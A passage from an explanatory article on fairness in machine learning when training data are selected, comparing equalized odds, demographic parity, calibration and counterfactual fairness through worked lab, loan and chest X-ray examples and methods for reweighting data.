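But among borrowers with the same credit record, both classes repay at the same rate. A model that uses the credit record therefore learns the correct chances of repayment, 95 and 80 percent, for rejected applicants as well as borrowers. In the lab example, by contrast, the model's predictions remain wrong even for people with the same lab results. The bank's model has a different problem if the bank rejects everyone of a certain kind, because the data then contain no examples of how such people repay.

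This changes if lenders act on unrecorded signs that an applicant will repay. Suppose half of the applicants with a poor record have a secure job, which raises their chance of repaying from 70 to 90 percent. The loan officer asks about jobs without writing down the answers. He ignores the answers of high-status applicants, but lends to low-status applicants with a poor record only if their job is secure.

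Among borrowers with a poor record, 80 percent of high-status people and 90 percent of low-status people now repay. The model would learn that low-status applicants with a poor record are safer than high-status ones, although the two classes are equally safe among all applicants. The error resembles the one in the lab example, but here the job affects both repayment and entry, and repayment itself still doesn't affect entry.

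Zhu and colleagues list access to financial services, income, employment and location among the influences on who appears in loan data. A lender can record most of these. Selection on predictors therefore describes an automated lender well if it decides only from stored applications, but it may not describe a loan officer who interviews applicants. The same question arises for law schools, which know later grades only for the students they admitted.

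### Special education

In American schools, Black pupils receive special education more often than white pupils. In *The Correlated Proxy Problem*, Souto-Maior, Shores and Fish (2025) ask how much of this difference comes from how schools select pupils and how much from pre-existing differences in disability.

Their data come from a national study that followed children from kindergarten to eighth grade. The study includes pupils whether or not they receive special education, so the sample is not selected on the outcome, which is special education placement.

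The error they describe comes from adjusting for test scores. Researchers often compare Black and white pupils with equal scores, hoping to compare pupils with equal needs. But a low score can result from a disability or poor schooling, and federal rules require schools to distinguish between the two.

Suppose there are 1,000 Black and 1,000 white pupils, and 100 in each group have a disability that lowers their scores. Another 300 Black pupils and 100 white pupils have low scores because of poor schooling. Schools place half of the low scorers in each group in special education, so twice as many Black pupils as white pupils are placed (200 and 100), even though disability is equally common in both groups. Among low scorers, race makes no difference to placement, so comparing only those pupils makes the schools' choices seem to add nothing to the inequality.

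Souto-Maior and colleagues conclude that adjusting for test scores probably leads researchers to greatly underestimate how much the selection process contributes to the difference. The problem is related to collider bias, because schooling and disability both affect the score. Among low scorers in the example, half of the white pupils but a quarter of the Black pupils have a disability. However, researchers introduce this problem by adjusting for the score, and they can analyse the same pupils without the adjustment. Researchers who have data only on police stops can't recover the people whom officers let pass.

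### Which cases match the lab example

The table lists each combination of data and label separately, because the same police records can have different structures for different labels.

| Data and label | Does the label affect entry? | Does the protected attribute affect entry? | Match with the lab example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab records: disease | Yes | Yes | The example itself |
| Police stops: carrying a weapon | Yes, through visible signs | Yes, if officers discriminate | Close, if race and carrying a weapon are otherwise unrelated |
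| Police stops: use of force | No, but unrecorded suspicion affects both | Yes, if officers discriminate | Partial; race may also affect force directly |
| Arrest files: prosecutor's charge | No, but the facts of the case affect both | Yes, if officers discriminate | None if researchers have all the facts the prosecutor used; otherwise partial |
| Loans: repayment | No, but the applicant's features affect both | Possibly | None, unless lenders act on unrecorded signs; then partial |
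| School survey: special education | No, the survey also covers pupils without it | Not through placement | None; the error comes from adjusting for test scores |

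## Why equalized odds fits selection on the label

Developers usually check a model for fairness by comparing its predictions across groups in the data they have. In selected data, the common comparisons give conflicting results, even for a rule that ignores social class. The causal graph of the lab example helps developers decide which comparison to rely on.

### Four fairness criteria

Three of the criteria compare statistics between groups. Each is equivalent to an independence statement, in which the sign ⊥ means "is independent of".

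| Criterion | What must be equal across classes | Independence statement |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of people the model flags | f(X) ⊥ A |
| Equalized odds | The share it flags among ill people, and the share it flags among healthy people | f(X) ⊥ A given Y |
| Calibration across groups | The share who are ill among people with the same prediction | Y ⊥ A given f(X) |

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced equalized odds as an alternative to demographic parity. They object that demographic parity can rule out even a perfect predictor. In the town's records, a model that diagnosed everyone correctly would flag 40 percent of low-status people and 22.9 percent of high-status people, so it would fail demographic parity. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds, which lets prediction rates differ between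 classes only because disease rates differ. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates but places no requirement on false positive rates.

All these criteria can apply to a yes-or-no decision or to a score, such as a predicted risk. For a score, equalized odds means that ill people have the same distribution of scores in both classes, and so do healthy people. Using the same threshold for both classes then produces equal error rates. Calibration doesn't always carry over from scores to decisions. Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that even if each score means the same risk in both groups, the people above a threshold can be ill at different rates, because one group may have more of the very high scores.

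*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a prediction as fair to an individual if its distribution would be the same had the person's protected attribute been different. Anthis and Veitch write this as f(X(a)) = f(X(a′)), where X(a) is the features the person would have had with A = a. This is not an independence statement, and no dataset can confirm it directly, because each person has only one class. Researchers also disagree about what such a counterfactual means for traits like race.

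A model that does not use class as an input can still violate counterfactual fairness if it uses a proxy that class affects, such as the vitamin level.

The three group criteria depend only on how predictions, labels and the protected attribute occur together. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria oblivious and prove that no oblivious test can distinguish certain causal structures that may call for different judgments about fairness. Developers therefore need to know something about how the data came about before they can choose among the criteria.

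### One rule in the records and in the town

The rule "flag if the marker is positive" is counterfactually fair because class affects neither the marker nor the way the rule uses it. The table compares the rule's results among the tested people and in the whole town.

| | Tested, high status | Tested, low status | Whole town, either class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ill people flagged | 80% | 80% | 80% |
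| Share of healthy people flagged | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Share of all people flagged | 26.0% | 38.0% | 17.0% |
| Share ill among the flagged | 70.3% | 84.2% | 47.1% |
| Share ill among the others | 6.2% | 12.9% | 2.4% |

The rule satisfies all three group criteria in the town, but only equalized odds in the records. There, demographic parity fails by 12 percentage points, and calibration fails because flagged low-status people have a higher risk than flagged high-status people. These differences come from who was tested, and changing the rule to remove them would cause harm.

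Suppose the clinic enforced demographic parity in the records by ignoring a random 900 of the 2,850 positive markers among low-status people. It would then flag 26 percent of each class, but it would find only 55 percent of ill low-status people, compared with 80 percent of ill high-status people. If it ignored the same share of low-status people's positive markers across the whole town, it would flag 11.6 percent of low-status people and 17 percent of high-status people, so demographic parity would fail in the town, where it had held before.

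### From counterfactual fairness to equalized odds

Kusner and colleagues prove that a predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not affect, directly or indirectly. A fair predictor could use an affected variable only if the attribute's effect on that variable did not change the prediction. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, give an example in which the attribute adds exactly 2 to a whole number, so a fair predictor could still use whether the number is odd or even. They prove that if all variables are discrete, almost no causal models allow such exceptions. In the lab example, a fair predictor can therefore use the marker but not the vitamin level.

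The only path between class and the marker is A → S ← Y → marker. In the whole town, the collider S blocks this path, so any prediction from the marker satisfies demographic parity.

In the records, the path between class and the prediction is open, so demographic parity fails. Conditioning on the disease closes the path, so among tested people with the same disease status, the prediction is independent of class, as equalized odds requires.

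The same steps work as a calculation:

P(marker | Y, A, S = 1) = P(marker | Y, A) = P(marker | Y)

The first equality holds because entry depends only on disease and class. Once we know both, learning that someone had a test doesn't help us predict their marker. The second holds because class does not affect the marker and has no other connection to it in the town.

The calculation also shows that the error rates in the records are the same as those in the town, so the clinic can measure the rates of 80 and 10 percent from its tested patients alone. Those patients are not enough to measure the share of the town that the rule would flag, or the risk among the people it flags.

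Calibration concerns a different path, A → S ← Y, which connects class and disease. The marker is not on this path, so conditioning on the prediction does not close it. Two tested people with the same prediction but different classes can still have different risks.

### A model that uses class

A model that is trained on the records and includes class as an input predicts a risk above 10 percent for everyone except high-status people with a negative marker. Suppose the clinic flags everyone above that threshold. The true positive rate is then 80 percent for high-status people and 100 percent for low-status people, and the false positive rate is 10 percent for high-status people and 100 percent for low-status people. Equalized odds fails because these rates differ by class. Counterfactual fairness also fails, because a high-status person with a negative marker would have been flagged if they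 had been low-status.

The same case illustrates Chouldechova's warning about thresholds. In the records, every predicted risk is exactly right. But among people above the 10 percent threshold, 70.3 percent of those with high status are ill, compared with 40 percent of those with low status.

A threshold of 50 percent would reproduce the marker rule, with equal error rates. A hospital that checked only this threshold would not notice that the scores depend on class. Among ill people, the average predicted risk is 57.5 percent for those of high status and 69.9 percent for those of low status.

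Hardt and colleagues repair such a model after training by setting a separate threshold for each group, with some random decisions where necessary, so that the error rates match. With thresholds of 10 percent for high status and 15 percent for low status, the class-aware model also reproduces the marker rule.

*Fairness and Robustness in Anti-Causal Prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) arrives at equalized odds without counterfactuals. In its example, a model detects pneumonia from chest X-rays, and both pneumonia and the patient's sex affect the image. The paper assumes that the model can recover the features through which pneumonia affects the image, and that sex does not alter these features. A prediction based on these features alone is independent of sex among patients with pneumonia and among patients without it. The most accurate predictor for the training data generally does not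 have this property, because it also uses signs of the patient's sex.

A fair predictor thus loses some accuracy in the training data, though Anthis and Veitch prove that under certain conditions the counterfactually fair predictor is the most accurate in unbiased data. Makar and D'Amour show that their preferred predictor violates demographic parity whenever sex and pneumonia are associated. The marker rule also violates it in the town's records.

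### An earlier result about text

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, had already proved that counterfactual fairness can imply equalized odds. They used the more general term counterfactual invariance for predictions that stay the same when an irrelevant variable changes. In one example, a model predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review, and the film's genre should not affect the prediction. Suppose the training data include only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, genre and rating become associated in the data. Genre corresponds to class here, and rating to disease.

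What invariance implies depends on the direction of the arrow between features and label:

- If the label causes the features, as when a reviewer's opinion shapes the text, invariance implies equalized odds.
- If the features cause the label and a common cause links the label to the irrelevant variable, without selection, invariance implies demographic parity.
- If the features cause the label and selection creates the link, without a common cause, invariance implies equalized odds, provided the association is purely spurious.

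The second case differs because the label is a collider. Suppose a model predicts from a product review's text how many readers will mark it as helpful, and the review's sentiment should not matter. If book buyers write more positive reviews and mark more reviews as helpful, the path is text → votes ← product type → sentiment. This path is blocked unless an analyst conditions on the votes. Comparing error rates does condition on them, so it would create the link the analyst wants to avoid.

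The third case needs the extra condition for a similar reason. If a feature affected by class also caused the label, conditioning on the label would connect that feature to the unaffected ones. In the lab example, the disease causes the marker, so the step from counterfactual fairness to equalized odds does not need this condition.

*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in a model of university admissions without confounding. That result does not apply to the lab records, where selection links class to the marker. Such cases are probably common, since *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) notes that the protected attribute almost always affects who is in a dataset. Under a different causal model, *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) finds that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to predictions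 having the same distribution in each group among people with the same value of a further variable. Equalized odds has the same form, with the label as that variable.

### The theorem of Anthis and Veitch

Veitch and colleagues proved implications in one direction only. Anthis and Veitch give conditions under which counterfactual fairness and a group criterion are equivalent, so that a predictor satisfies one exactly when it satisfies the other. Their Theorem 2 rests on these assumptions:

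- A causal graph without cycles describes how the data came about. It contains A, Y, the features that A does not affect and the features that have no causal connection to Y.
- The association between A and Y is purely spurious, so no feature belongs to both causal stories.
- No common cause affects both A and X, or both A and Y.
- Faithfulness holds between A, Y and the part of X that the predictor uses.

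They present the theorem for an attribute, a label and a prediction with two values each, and extend it to scores. In the theorem, whether a path is open depends on the selection that has already taken place, so in the lab example S is fixed at 1. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to:

- demographic parity if and only if no open path connects A with the unaffected features;
- equalized odds if and only if every path between A and the unaffected features is either open and contains Y, or blocked by a variable other than Y;
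- calibration if and only if every path between A and Y is either open and contains the unaffected features, or blocked by some other variable.

In the lab graph, the path from A to the marker is open and contains Y, so equalized odds is the matching criterion. Corollary 2.2 gives this result for selection on the label in general, along with the matching criteria for two other structures. Another corollary extends the theorem to seven more criteria, including equal opportunity.

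### Which direction needs faithfulness

The step from counterfactual fairness to equalized odds does not need faithfulness. It uses only the rule that blocked paths create no association.

The reverse step, from equal error rates in both classes to the conclusion that the model doesn't use the vitamin level, does need faithfulness. If the model used the vitamin level, the path A → vitamin level → f(X) would be open even among people with the same disease status. By faithfulness, the error rates would then be unequal. Since they are equal, the model doesn't use the vitamin level.

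Without faithfulness, this conclusion can be wrong. Suppose the lab has a second marker that is as accurate as the first, but the two sometimes disagree. A rule uses the first marker for people with a low vitamin level and the second for everyone else. It flags 80 percent of ill people and 10 percent of healthy people in both classes, so it satisfies equalized odds. But someone who is positive only on the first marker is flagged if their vitamin level is low and not if it is normal. Because class affects the vitamin level, changing people's class would cause some to be flagged and as many others to lose their flag.

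Veitch and colleagues therefore called their independence conditions necessary but not sufficient for invariance. Fawkes and Evans go further and prove that no set of independences limits how often a change in the attribute would change the outcome. Their simplest case has one attribute with two values and one yes-or-no outcome. If half of each group gets a yes, the data would look the same whether the attribute made no difference to anyone or decided everyone's outcome, with half of all people getting a yes only if they belong to the first group and the other half only if they belong to the second.

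If the graph is right and the sample is large, unequal error rates in the lab records are good evidence that a model is not counterfactually fair. Equal error rates are weaker evidence that it is fair, because they can also arise when effects cancel exactly. Researchers often defend faithfulness, the assumption that rules this out, by arguing that exact cancellation would be an extremely unlikely coincidence. But Fawkes and Evans point out that among the discrete models that satisfy the independences, those with true invariance are just as exceptional. Cancellation is also less of a coincidence when someone has tuned a model to equalize its error rates, as Hardt and colleagues do with their thresholds.

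The claim that the other criteria fail also depends on faithfulness. Under the testing pattern of 80, 30, 40 and 15 percent, class and disease are unrelated in the records. In each class, the marker rule then flags 26 percent of the tested people, 70.3 percent of those flagged are ill, and all three group criteria hold.

### Measurement error and selection on predictors

In the structure that Anthis and Veitch call measurement error, the data contain an imperfect version of the label, and class affects the errors. Their example is predicting whether someone will commit another crime. The records show only crimes that someone reported and prosecutors pursued, and race may affect both steps without affecting who commits crimes.

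If developers keep everyone in the town in the data and record untested people as healthy, the path is marker ← disease → recorded diagnosis ← class. The recorded diagnosis is a collider and blocks the path, so a prediction from the marker satisfies demographic parity. Comparing error rates means conditioning on the recorded diagnosis, which opens the path. Whether equalized odds or demographic parity fits the same clinic's data can therefore depend on what the developers do with untested people.

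A bank that lends according to credit record and class selects on predictors. Among borrowers, the path class → S ← credit record → repayment is open. Conditioning on the credit record closes it, so calibration is the matching criterion. Demographic parity and equalized odds fail because class and credit record are directly associated among borrowers, even among those who repaid.

The table applies one counterfactually fair rule to each dataset. The first two columns use the marker rule. The third uses the rule "predict repayment if the credit record is good", on the assumption that class does not affect the record. Each cell gives the figure for high status, then for low status.

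| | Selection on the label: tested people only | Measurement error: untested people recorded as healthy | Selection on predictors: loans granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a positive prediction | 26.0%, 38.0% | 17.0%, 17.0% | 62.5%, 83.3% |
| True positive rate | 80%, 80% | 80%, 80% | 66.4%, 85.6% |
| False positive rate | 10%, 10% | 11.5%, 13.0% | 29.4%, 55.6% |
| Share with the label among positive predictions | 70.3%, 84.2% | 37.6%, 28.2% | 95%, 95% |
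| Share with the label among negative predictions | 6.2%, 12.9% | 1.9%, 1.4% | 80%, 80% |
| Matching criterion | Equalized odds | Demographic parity | Calibration |

The proof for calibration treats conditioning on the prediction as if it were conditioning on the unaffected features. This works if the prediction is the correct chance of repayment given those features, but a coarser prediction can lose information. Suppose borrowers with good, fair and poor records repay 95, 85 and 75 percent of their loans. The high-status borrowers include 400 people with good records and 300 with fair ones, and the low-status borrowers include 400 and 100. If a rule predicts repayment for everyone with a good or fair record, 90.7 percent of the high-status people it approves repay, compared with 93 percent of the low-status people, so calibration fails even though the rule ignores class. Equalized odds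 does not have this problem in the lab example, because any prediction made from the marker alone is independent of class in the same way the marker is.

### Why the criteria conflict in the records

The conflict between fairness criteria became widely known through COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The tool's defenders replied that its scores were calibrated. Chouldechova shows that both findings can be right. In the Florida data behind the dispute, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. If a high-risk rating means the same chance of reoffending in both groups, this difference in base rates means that their error rates must differ.

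Her equation is easiest to read in terms of odds:

odds of disease after a flag = odds of disease in the group × true positive rate / false positive rate

A flag from the marker rule multiplies the odds of disease by 80/10, or 8, in both classes. Among tested people, the odds rise from 0.30 to 2.37 for high status and from 0.67 to 5.33 for low status. The odds ratio of 0.44 that selection created is therefore unchanged among flagged people.

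Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) prove in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that a classifier can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds only if the groups' base rates are equal or its true positive rate equals its false positive rate, in which case its predictions are independent of the label. Under equalized odds, the difference between the shares flagged in the two groups equals the difference in base rates times the difference between the true and false positive rates. In the records, this is 17.1 percentage points times 0.7, which gives the 12-point gap.

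Demographic parity and calibration also conflict in the records, because the share of ill people differs between the classes. If a rule flagged the same share of each class, and people with the same prediction had the same risk in both classes, then both classes would have the same share of ill people.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a general version of the conflict between calibration and equal errors for risk scores. Their three conditions are that people with a given score are ill at exactly that rate in each group, that ill people have the same average score in both groups, and that healthy people also have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

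A short calculation shows why. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of ill people and y that of healthy people. Since the scores are calibrated, their average in the group must equal the base rate:

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

If x and y are the same in both groups, only one value of p solves this equation, unless prediction is perfect (x is 1 and y is 0). Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that the three conditions can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

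They do not recommend which condition to give up. In the lab example, the causal graph gives a reason to keep equalized odds. The difference in base rates exists only because of selection, and equalized odds is the only group criterion that the marker rule satisfies both in the records and in the town.

Kusner and colleagues argue that counterfactual fairness makes such conflicts irrelevant. They reason that if the protected attribute and the label are associated and have no common cause, the attribute must affect the label. A model should therefore predict from things the attribute does not affect, and its predictions would then be independent of the attribute. This argument leaves out selection, which associates class with disease in the town's records although neither affects the other. Even predictions from the marker, which class does not affect, are associated with class in those records.

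Enforcing the wrong criterion in the records can make a fair rule unfair in the town. The clinic could equalize the risk of illness among flagged, tested people at 70.3 percent for both classes by also flagging about 15 percent of the low-status people with a negative marker, chosen at random. If it then used this rule on the whole town, 47.1 percent of flagged high-status people would be ill, compared with 28.3 percent of flagged low-status people. The clinic would also flag 23 percent of healthy low-status people, compared with 10 percent of healthy high-status people.

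## Training a model to undo the selection

Developers can counter selection by giving some records more weight than others or by restricting a model's predictions. Either approach can remove the false link between class and disease. However, developers cannot tell from the records alone how common the disease is in the town, and without that figure the predicted risks remain too high.

### Weights from the chance of entry

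The most direct method weights each record by 1 divided by the person's chance of entering the dataset. Healthy low-status people had a 10 percent chance of being tested, so each of their records counts for 10 people. The weights are 1.25 for ill high-status people, 3.33 for healthy high-status people and 1.67 for ill low-status people. The 25,000 weighted records then represent all 100,000 people in the town, with 10 percent ill in each class. A model trained on them learns the true risk of illness after a positive marker, which is 47.1 percent.

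Weighting reduces precision somewhat, because 4,500 records now represent 45,000 healthy low-status people. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the weighted records are about as informative as a random sample of 16,300.

The harder problem is estimating each person's chance of entering the dataset. Van Alten and colleagues could use the census to weight UK Biobank, but a clinic would need a survey that also examines untested people.

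The developer needs less information if entry depends only on disease and class. Selection then multiplies the odds of disease by one factor per class, as Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) also prove in *How to be fair?*. A developer who knows the true base rate in each class can work out both factors and divide the predicted odds by them. In the town, the odds of disease among high-status people are 0.11, compared with 0.30 in the records, so the developer multiplies each high-status person's predicted odds by 0.375, and each low-status person's by one sixth. After a positive marker, this lowers the predicted risk from 70.3 percent for high-status people and 84.2 percent for low-status people to 47.1 percent for both.

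Favier and colleagues point out that such a correction never changes how people rank within a class. For yes-or-no decisions, it is therefore equivalent to using a different threshold for each class. If the clinic wanted to treat everyone whose true risk was above 30 percent, it could keep the uncorrected model and treat high-status people with a predicted risk above 53 percent and low-status people with a predicted risk above 72 percent.

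### Weights from the records alone

A developer who knows neither the chances of entry nor the base rates can still compute weights that remove the link between class and disease. Each combination of class (A) and disease (Y) gets the weight P(Y)P(A)/P(Y,A), with all three probabilities taken from the selected data. The numerator is the share of records the combination would have if class and disease were unrelated, and the denominator is its actual share. In the records, 28 percent of people are ill and 70 percent have high status, so ill high-status people would make up 19.6 percent if the two were unrelated. They actually make up 16 percent, so their weight is 19.6/16 = 1.225.

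| Group | Records | Weight | Weighted records |
|---|---|---|---|
| High status, ill | 4,000 | 1.225 | 4,900 |
| High status, healthy | 13,500 | 0.933 | 12,600 |
| Low status, ill | 3,000 | 0.7 | 2,100 |
| Low status, healthy | 4,500 | 1.2 | 5,400 |

Computer scientists call this method reweighing. In the weighted records, 28 percent of each class is ill, so class no longer helps to predict disease. The vitamin level reflects only class, so using it as a proxy wouldn't improve the predictions of a model trained on these records without class as an input.

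But the base rate in the weighted records is still 28 percent instead of 10, so the model learns the same inflated risks as one that uses only the marker: 75.7 percent after a positive result and 8.0 percent after a negative one. If the developer knows the town's overall base rate, one more step corrects both figures:

corrected odds = learned odds × (odds of disease in the town / odds of disease in the weighted records)

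The odds of disease are 0.111 in the town and 0.389 in the weighted records, so the factor is their ratio, 0.286. Multiplying by it reduces the odds after a positive marker from 3.11 to 0.89, a risk of 47.1 percent, and reduces the risk after a negative marker to 2.4 percent.

This method needs only one number from outside the records, but it assumes that class and disease are unrelated in the town. If poor people really were ill more often, the weights would remove that difference along with the false one created by selection.

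The missing number can't be calculated from the records, because many different selection processes fit the same selected data, as Favier and colleagues prove. For example, 20 percent of each class could be ill, and the clinic could have tested 40 percent of ill high-status people, 33.75 percent of healthy high-status people, 30 percent of ill low-status people and 11.25 percent of healthy low-status people. The clinic would then have the same 25,000 records, but the true risk after a positive marker would be 66.7 percent.

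The records allow a partial check of the assumed structure. If class makes no difference to the true risk once the lab results are known, and entry depends only on disease and class, the odds ratio between the classes must be the same for every lab result. In the clinic's records it is 0.44 both for people with a positive marker and for people with a negative one. A difference larger than chance could explain would mean that at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but equal figures do not prove that the assumptions are right.

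Demographic parity in the records is a poor check on such a correction, as it was for the marker rule. Favier and colleagues show that even the true risks can violate parity in selected data. In the clinic's records, the correct model predicts an average risk of 14.0 percent for high-status people and 19.4 percent for low-status people.

### When the best fair model is the best model

Anthis and Veitch prove that, under certain conditions, a fair model trained on selected data is also the most accurate model for the whole population. Their Theorem 1 concerns the counterfactually fair predictor with the lowest average loss in the selected data. The loss must be a proper scoring rule, such as squared error, which is lowest on average when a model predicts the true probabilities. If selection was on predictors, this predictor also has the lowest average loss of any predictor, fair or not, in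 a target population without selection. If selection was on the label, the theorem also requires the label to be equally common in the selected data and the target population.

The proof uses Bayes' theorem. In the lab example, a fair predictor can use only the marker, so its best prediction is the share of people with the same marker result who are ill. This share depends on the marker's accuracy and on how common the disease is. Selection on the label doesn't change the marker's accuracy, so if the disease were as common in the dataset as in the town, the prediction would be right for the town. Class could not improve it, because class and disease are unrelated in the town.

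The town does not meet this condition, and neither does any other version of the example in which illness makes a test more likely in both classes. In all these cases, more than 10 percent of the tested people in each class are ill, so more than 10 percent of all tested people are ill. A link could appear without changing the overall rate only if illness made a test less likely in one of the classes, which seems implausible for lab work that people have because they feel unwell.

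Across the whole town, a model that uses class has an average squared error of 0.083, compared with 0.078 for the best fair model trained on the records and 0.062 for a model with the true risks. Removing the link between class and disease therefore eliminates about a quarter of the avoidable error, and correcting the base rate eliminates the rest.

### Averaging over class

Anthis and Veitch also give a simple way to build a counterfactually fair predictor. They train an ordinary model with the protected attribute as an input, then use it to make two predictions for each person, once as a member of each group. They average the two, weighting each by that group's share of the target population. For anyone in the town with a positive marker, the final prediction is the average of 70.3 and 84.2 percent, or 77.3 percent.

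A model trained without class as an input uses the vitamin level as a proxy for class. Including class prevents this because, assuming the association is purely spurious, the vitamin level does not improve the predictions of a model that already has class. Averaging then removes the influence of class itself.

The averaged predictor is fair, but it is not exactly the predictor in Theorem 1, which gives 75.7 percent after a positive marker. The averaged predictor also does not correct the base rate. The table compares the methods in the town.

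| Method | Information needed from outside the records | Risk after a positive marker: high, low | Risk after a negative marker: high, low | Average squared error in the town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model with class as an input | None | 70.3%, 84.2% | 6.2%, 12.9% | 0.083 |
| Average over class | Share of each class in the town | 77.3%, 77.3% | 9.5%, 9.5% | 0.082 |
| Reweighing | None | 75.7%, 75.7% | 8.0%, 8.0% | 0.078 |
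| Reweighing and base-rate correction | Overall base rate | 47.1%, 47.1% | 2.4%, 2.4% | 0.062 |
| Weights of 1/(chance of entry) | Chance of entry for each combination of class and disease | 47.1%, 47.1% | 2.4%, 2.4% | 0.062 |

Anthis and Veitch tested the averaged predictor on the Adult dataset, census records that researchers often use to test models that predict income. They simulated a protected attribute by assigning people to two groups of equal size. In one group, they set each person's recorded race to "Other" with a probability of 80 percent, so that the protected attribute affected one of the features. These data served as the target. They then introduced selection on the label in the same group, with a probability of 50 percent, and trained models on the result.

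| Predictor | Accuracy in the selected data | Accuracy in the target data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model with the protected attribute | 87.71% | 85.66% |
| Model without the protected attribute | 86.86% | 86.52% |
| Averaged predictor | 86.10% | 86.63% |
| Model trained on the target data | – | 86.55% |

The ordinary model was the most accurate in the selected data and the least accurate in the target data. The averaged predictor had the opposite pattern, and its equalized-odds gap was only −0.002. It violated demographic parity by 0.132 and calibration by 0.223, as expected under selection on the label.

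The experiment is good evidence that the ordinary model loses accuracy when the selection disappears, but weak evidence that averaging works better than leaving out the protected attribute. The two methods differ in accuracy by only 0.11 percentage points on the target data. Differences of this size may be noise, since the averaged predictor also did slightly better than the model trained on the target data. Accuracy also counts only yes-or-no predictions, so it would not reveal inflated risk estimates unless the inflation pushed them over the threshold.

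In the same experiment, selection on predictors barely affected accuracy, and all three models trained on the selected data scored about 87.0 percent in the target. When the labels contained errors that depended on the protected attribute, the averaged predictor scored 82.0 percent and the ordinary model 80.3 percent, both far below the 86.7 percent of a model trained on the target data. Theorem 1 gives no guarantee for that case, because the training data do not contain the true labels.

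### Why equal error rates make a model more stable

Makar and D'Amour give a reason to want equalized odds that doesn't depend on views about fairness. A model that satisfies equalized odds keeps the same average error when the link between group and disease changes. They consider populations in which the disease is equally common and looks the same on an X-ray, but the share of women among ill and among healthy people may differ.

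A model's average error is a weighted average of its errors in four groups: ill women, ill men, healthy women and healthy men. Under equalized odds for scores, the average error is the same for ill women and ill men, and the same for healthy women and healthy men. The share of women among the ill or the healthy therefore doesn't affect the model's overall average error. For example, the marker rule is wrong for 11 percent of people in any population where 10 percent are ill, whether the ill people are mostly rich or mostly poor.

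The guarantee does not cover changes in the base rate. The same rule is wrong for 12.8 percent of the clinic's tested patients, 28 percent of whom are ill. Makar and D'Amour note that they could extend their result to such changes by reweighting the error.

They also prove that, among all models whose error stays the same across these populations, the most accurate one satisfies equalized odds. This suggests an indirect way to train a fair model. Developers can weight the data by P(Y)P(A)/P(Y,A) to imitate a population in which group and disease are unrelated, then penalize the model for treating the groups differently in the weighted data.

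### The chest X-ray experiment

Makar and D'Amour tested this idea on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. They kept only X-rays that definitely showed pneumonia or definitely showed no abnormality, which left 21,232 studies. They used 70 percent of these for training and validation and the rest for testing.

They then made the training data misleading by leaving out many women without pneumonia. In the remaining data, 30 percent of patients had pneumonia, and women made up 90 percent of the patients with pneumonia but 10 percent of those without it. This is selection on the label, because a patient's chance of staying in the data depended on both diagnosis and sex.

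In each of the six test sets, 30 percent of patients again had pneumonia, but the link with sex varied. The share of women among patients with pneumonia was 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 or 95 percent, and the share of men among healthy patients was the same. At 50 percent, sex and pneumonia were unrelated. At 10 percent, the link was strong but opposite to the link in the training data.

All the models used the same type of neural network, which had already learned to recognize everyday images. The researchers compared four ways of training it further:

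- Ordinary training had no fairness penalty.
- The conditional penalty compared women and men with the same diagnosis, which enforces equalized odds directly.
- The marginal penalty compared all women with all men, which enforces demographic parity.
- The weighted penalty also compared all women with all men, but only after weighting the data so that sex and pneumonia were unrelated.

The penalties applied to the network's internal representation of each image and used the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions that is zero only if the two are identical.

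The ordinary network did best when the test data resembled the training data, but its performance fell quickly as the link between sex and pneumonia weakened or reversed, because it had learned to use a patient's sex as a shortcut. The marginal penalty overcorrected, so the network used sex in the opposite direction. With the conditional penalty, the network still relied somewhat on sex. The network trained with the weighted penalty scored lower than the ordinary and conditional-penalty networks on test data that resembled the training data, but it scored highest on the test sets that differed most from the training data.

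Models whose error varied less across the test sets also came closer to equalized odds, but not always to demographic parity. The model trained with the marginal penalty came closer to demographic parity than the one trained with the weighted penalty, even though its error varied more.

In theory, the conditional penalty should have worked as well as the weighted one. Makar and D'Amour attribute its poorer result to small samples. The network learned from batches of 64 images, and the conditional penalty splits each batch by diagnosis before comparing the sexes. With these proportions, an average batch contains about 19 patients with pneumonia, of whom only two are men, so comparing the sexes within that group is very unreliable.

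The weighted penalty avoids this split, but it can be unstable if a few records have very large weights. Here, each man with pneumonia has a weight of 6.6 and each woman with pneumonia a weight of 0.38. To choose between the methods, Makar and D'Amour suggest comparing the conditional penalty in the training data with its value in the validation data. If the two differ greatly, the weighted penalty is probably better.

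The experiment closely tests the lab example's structure on real medical images, and it supports the claim that equalized odds and stability go together. However, the researchers created the selection themselves and kept the share of pneumonia patients at 30 percent throughout. A hospital that tests people because they are ill also changes the base rate, and the experiment doesn't show how accurate the predicted risks would be in that case.

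### When ill people are missing from one group

A fairness constraint can also make yes-or-no decisions more accurate. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) study data that represents one group correctly but omits some people with a positive label, at random, from the other group. They ask whether training on such data can still produce the rule that makes the fewest errors in the full population.

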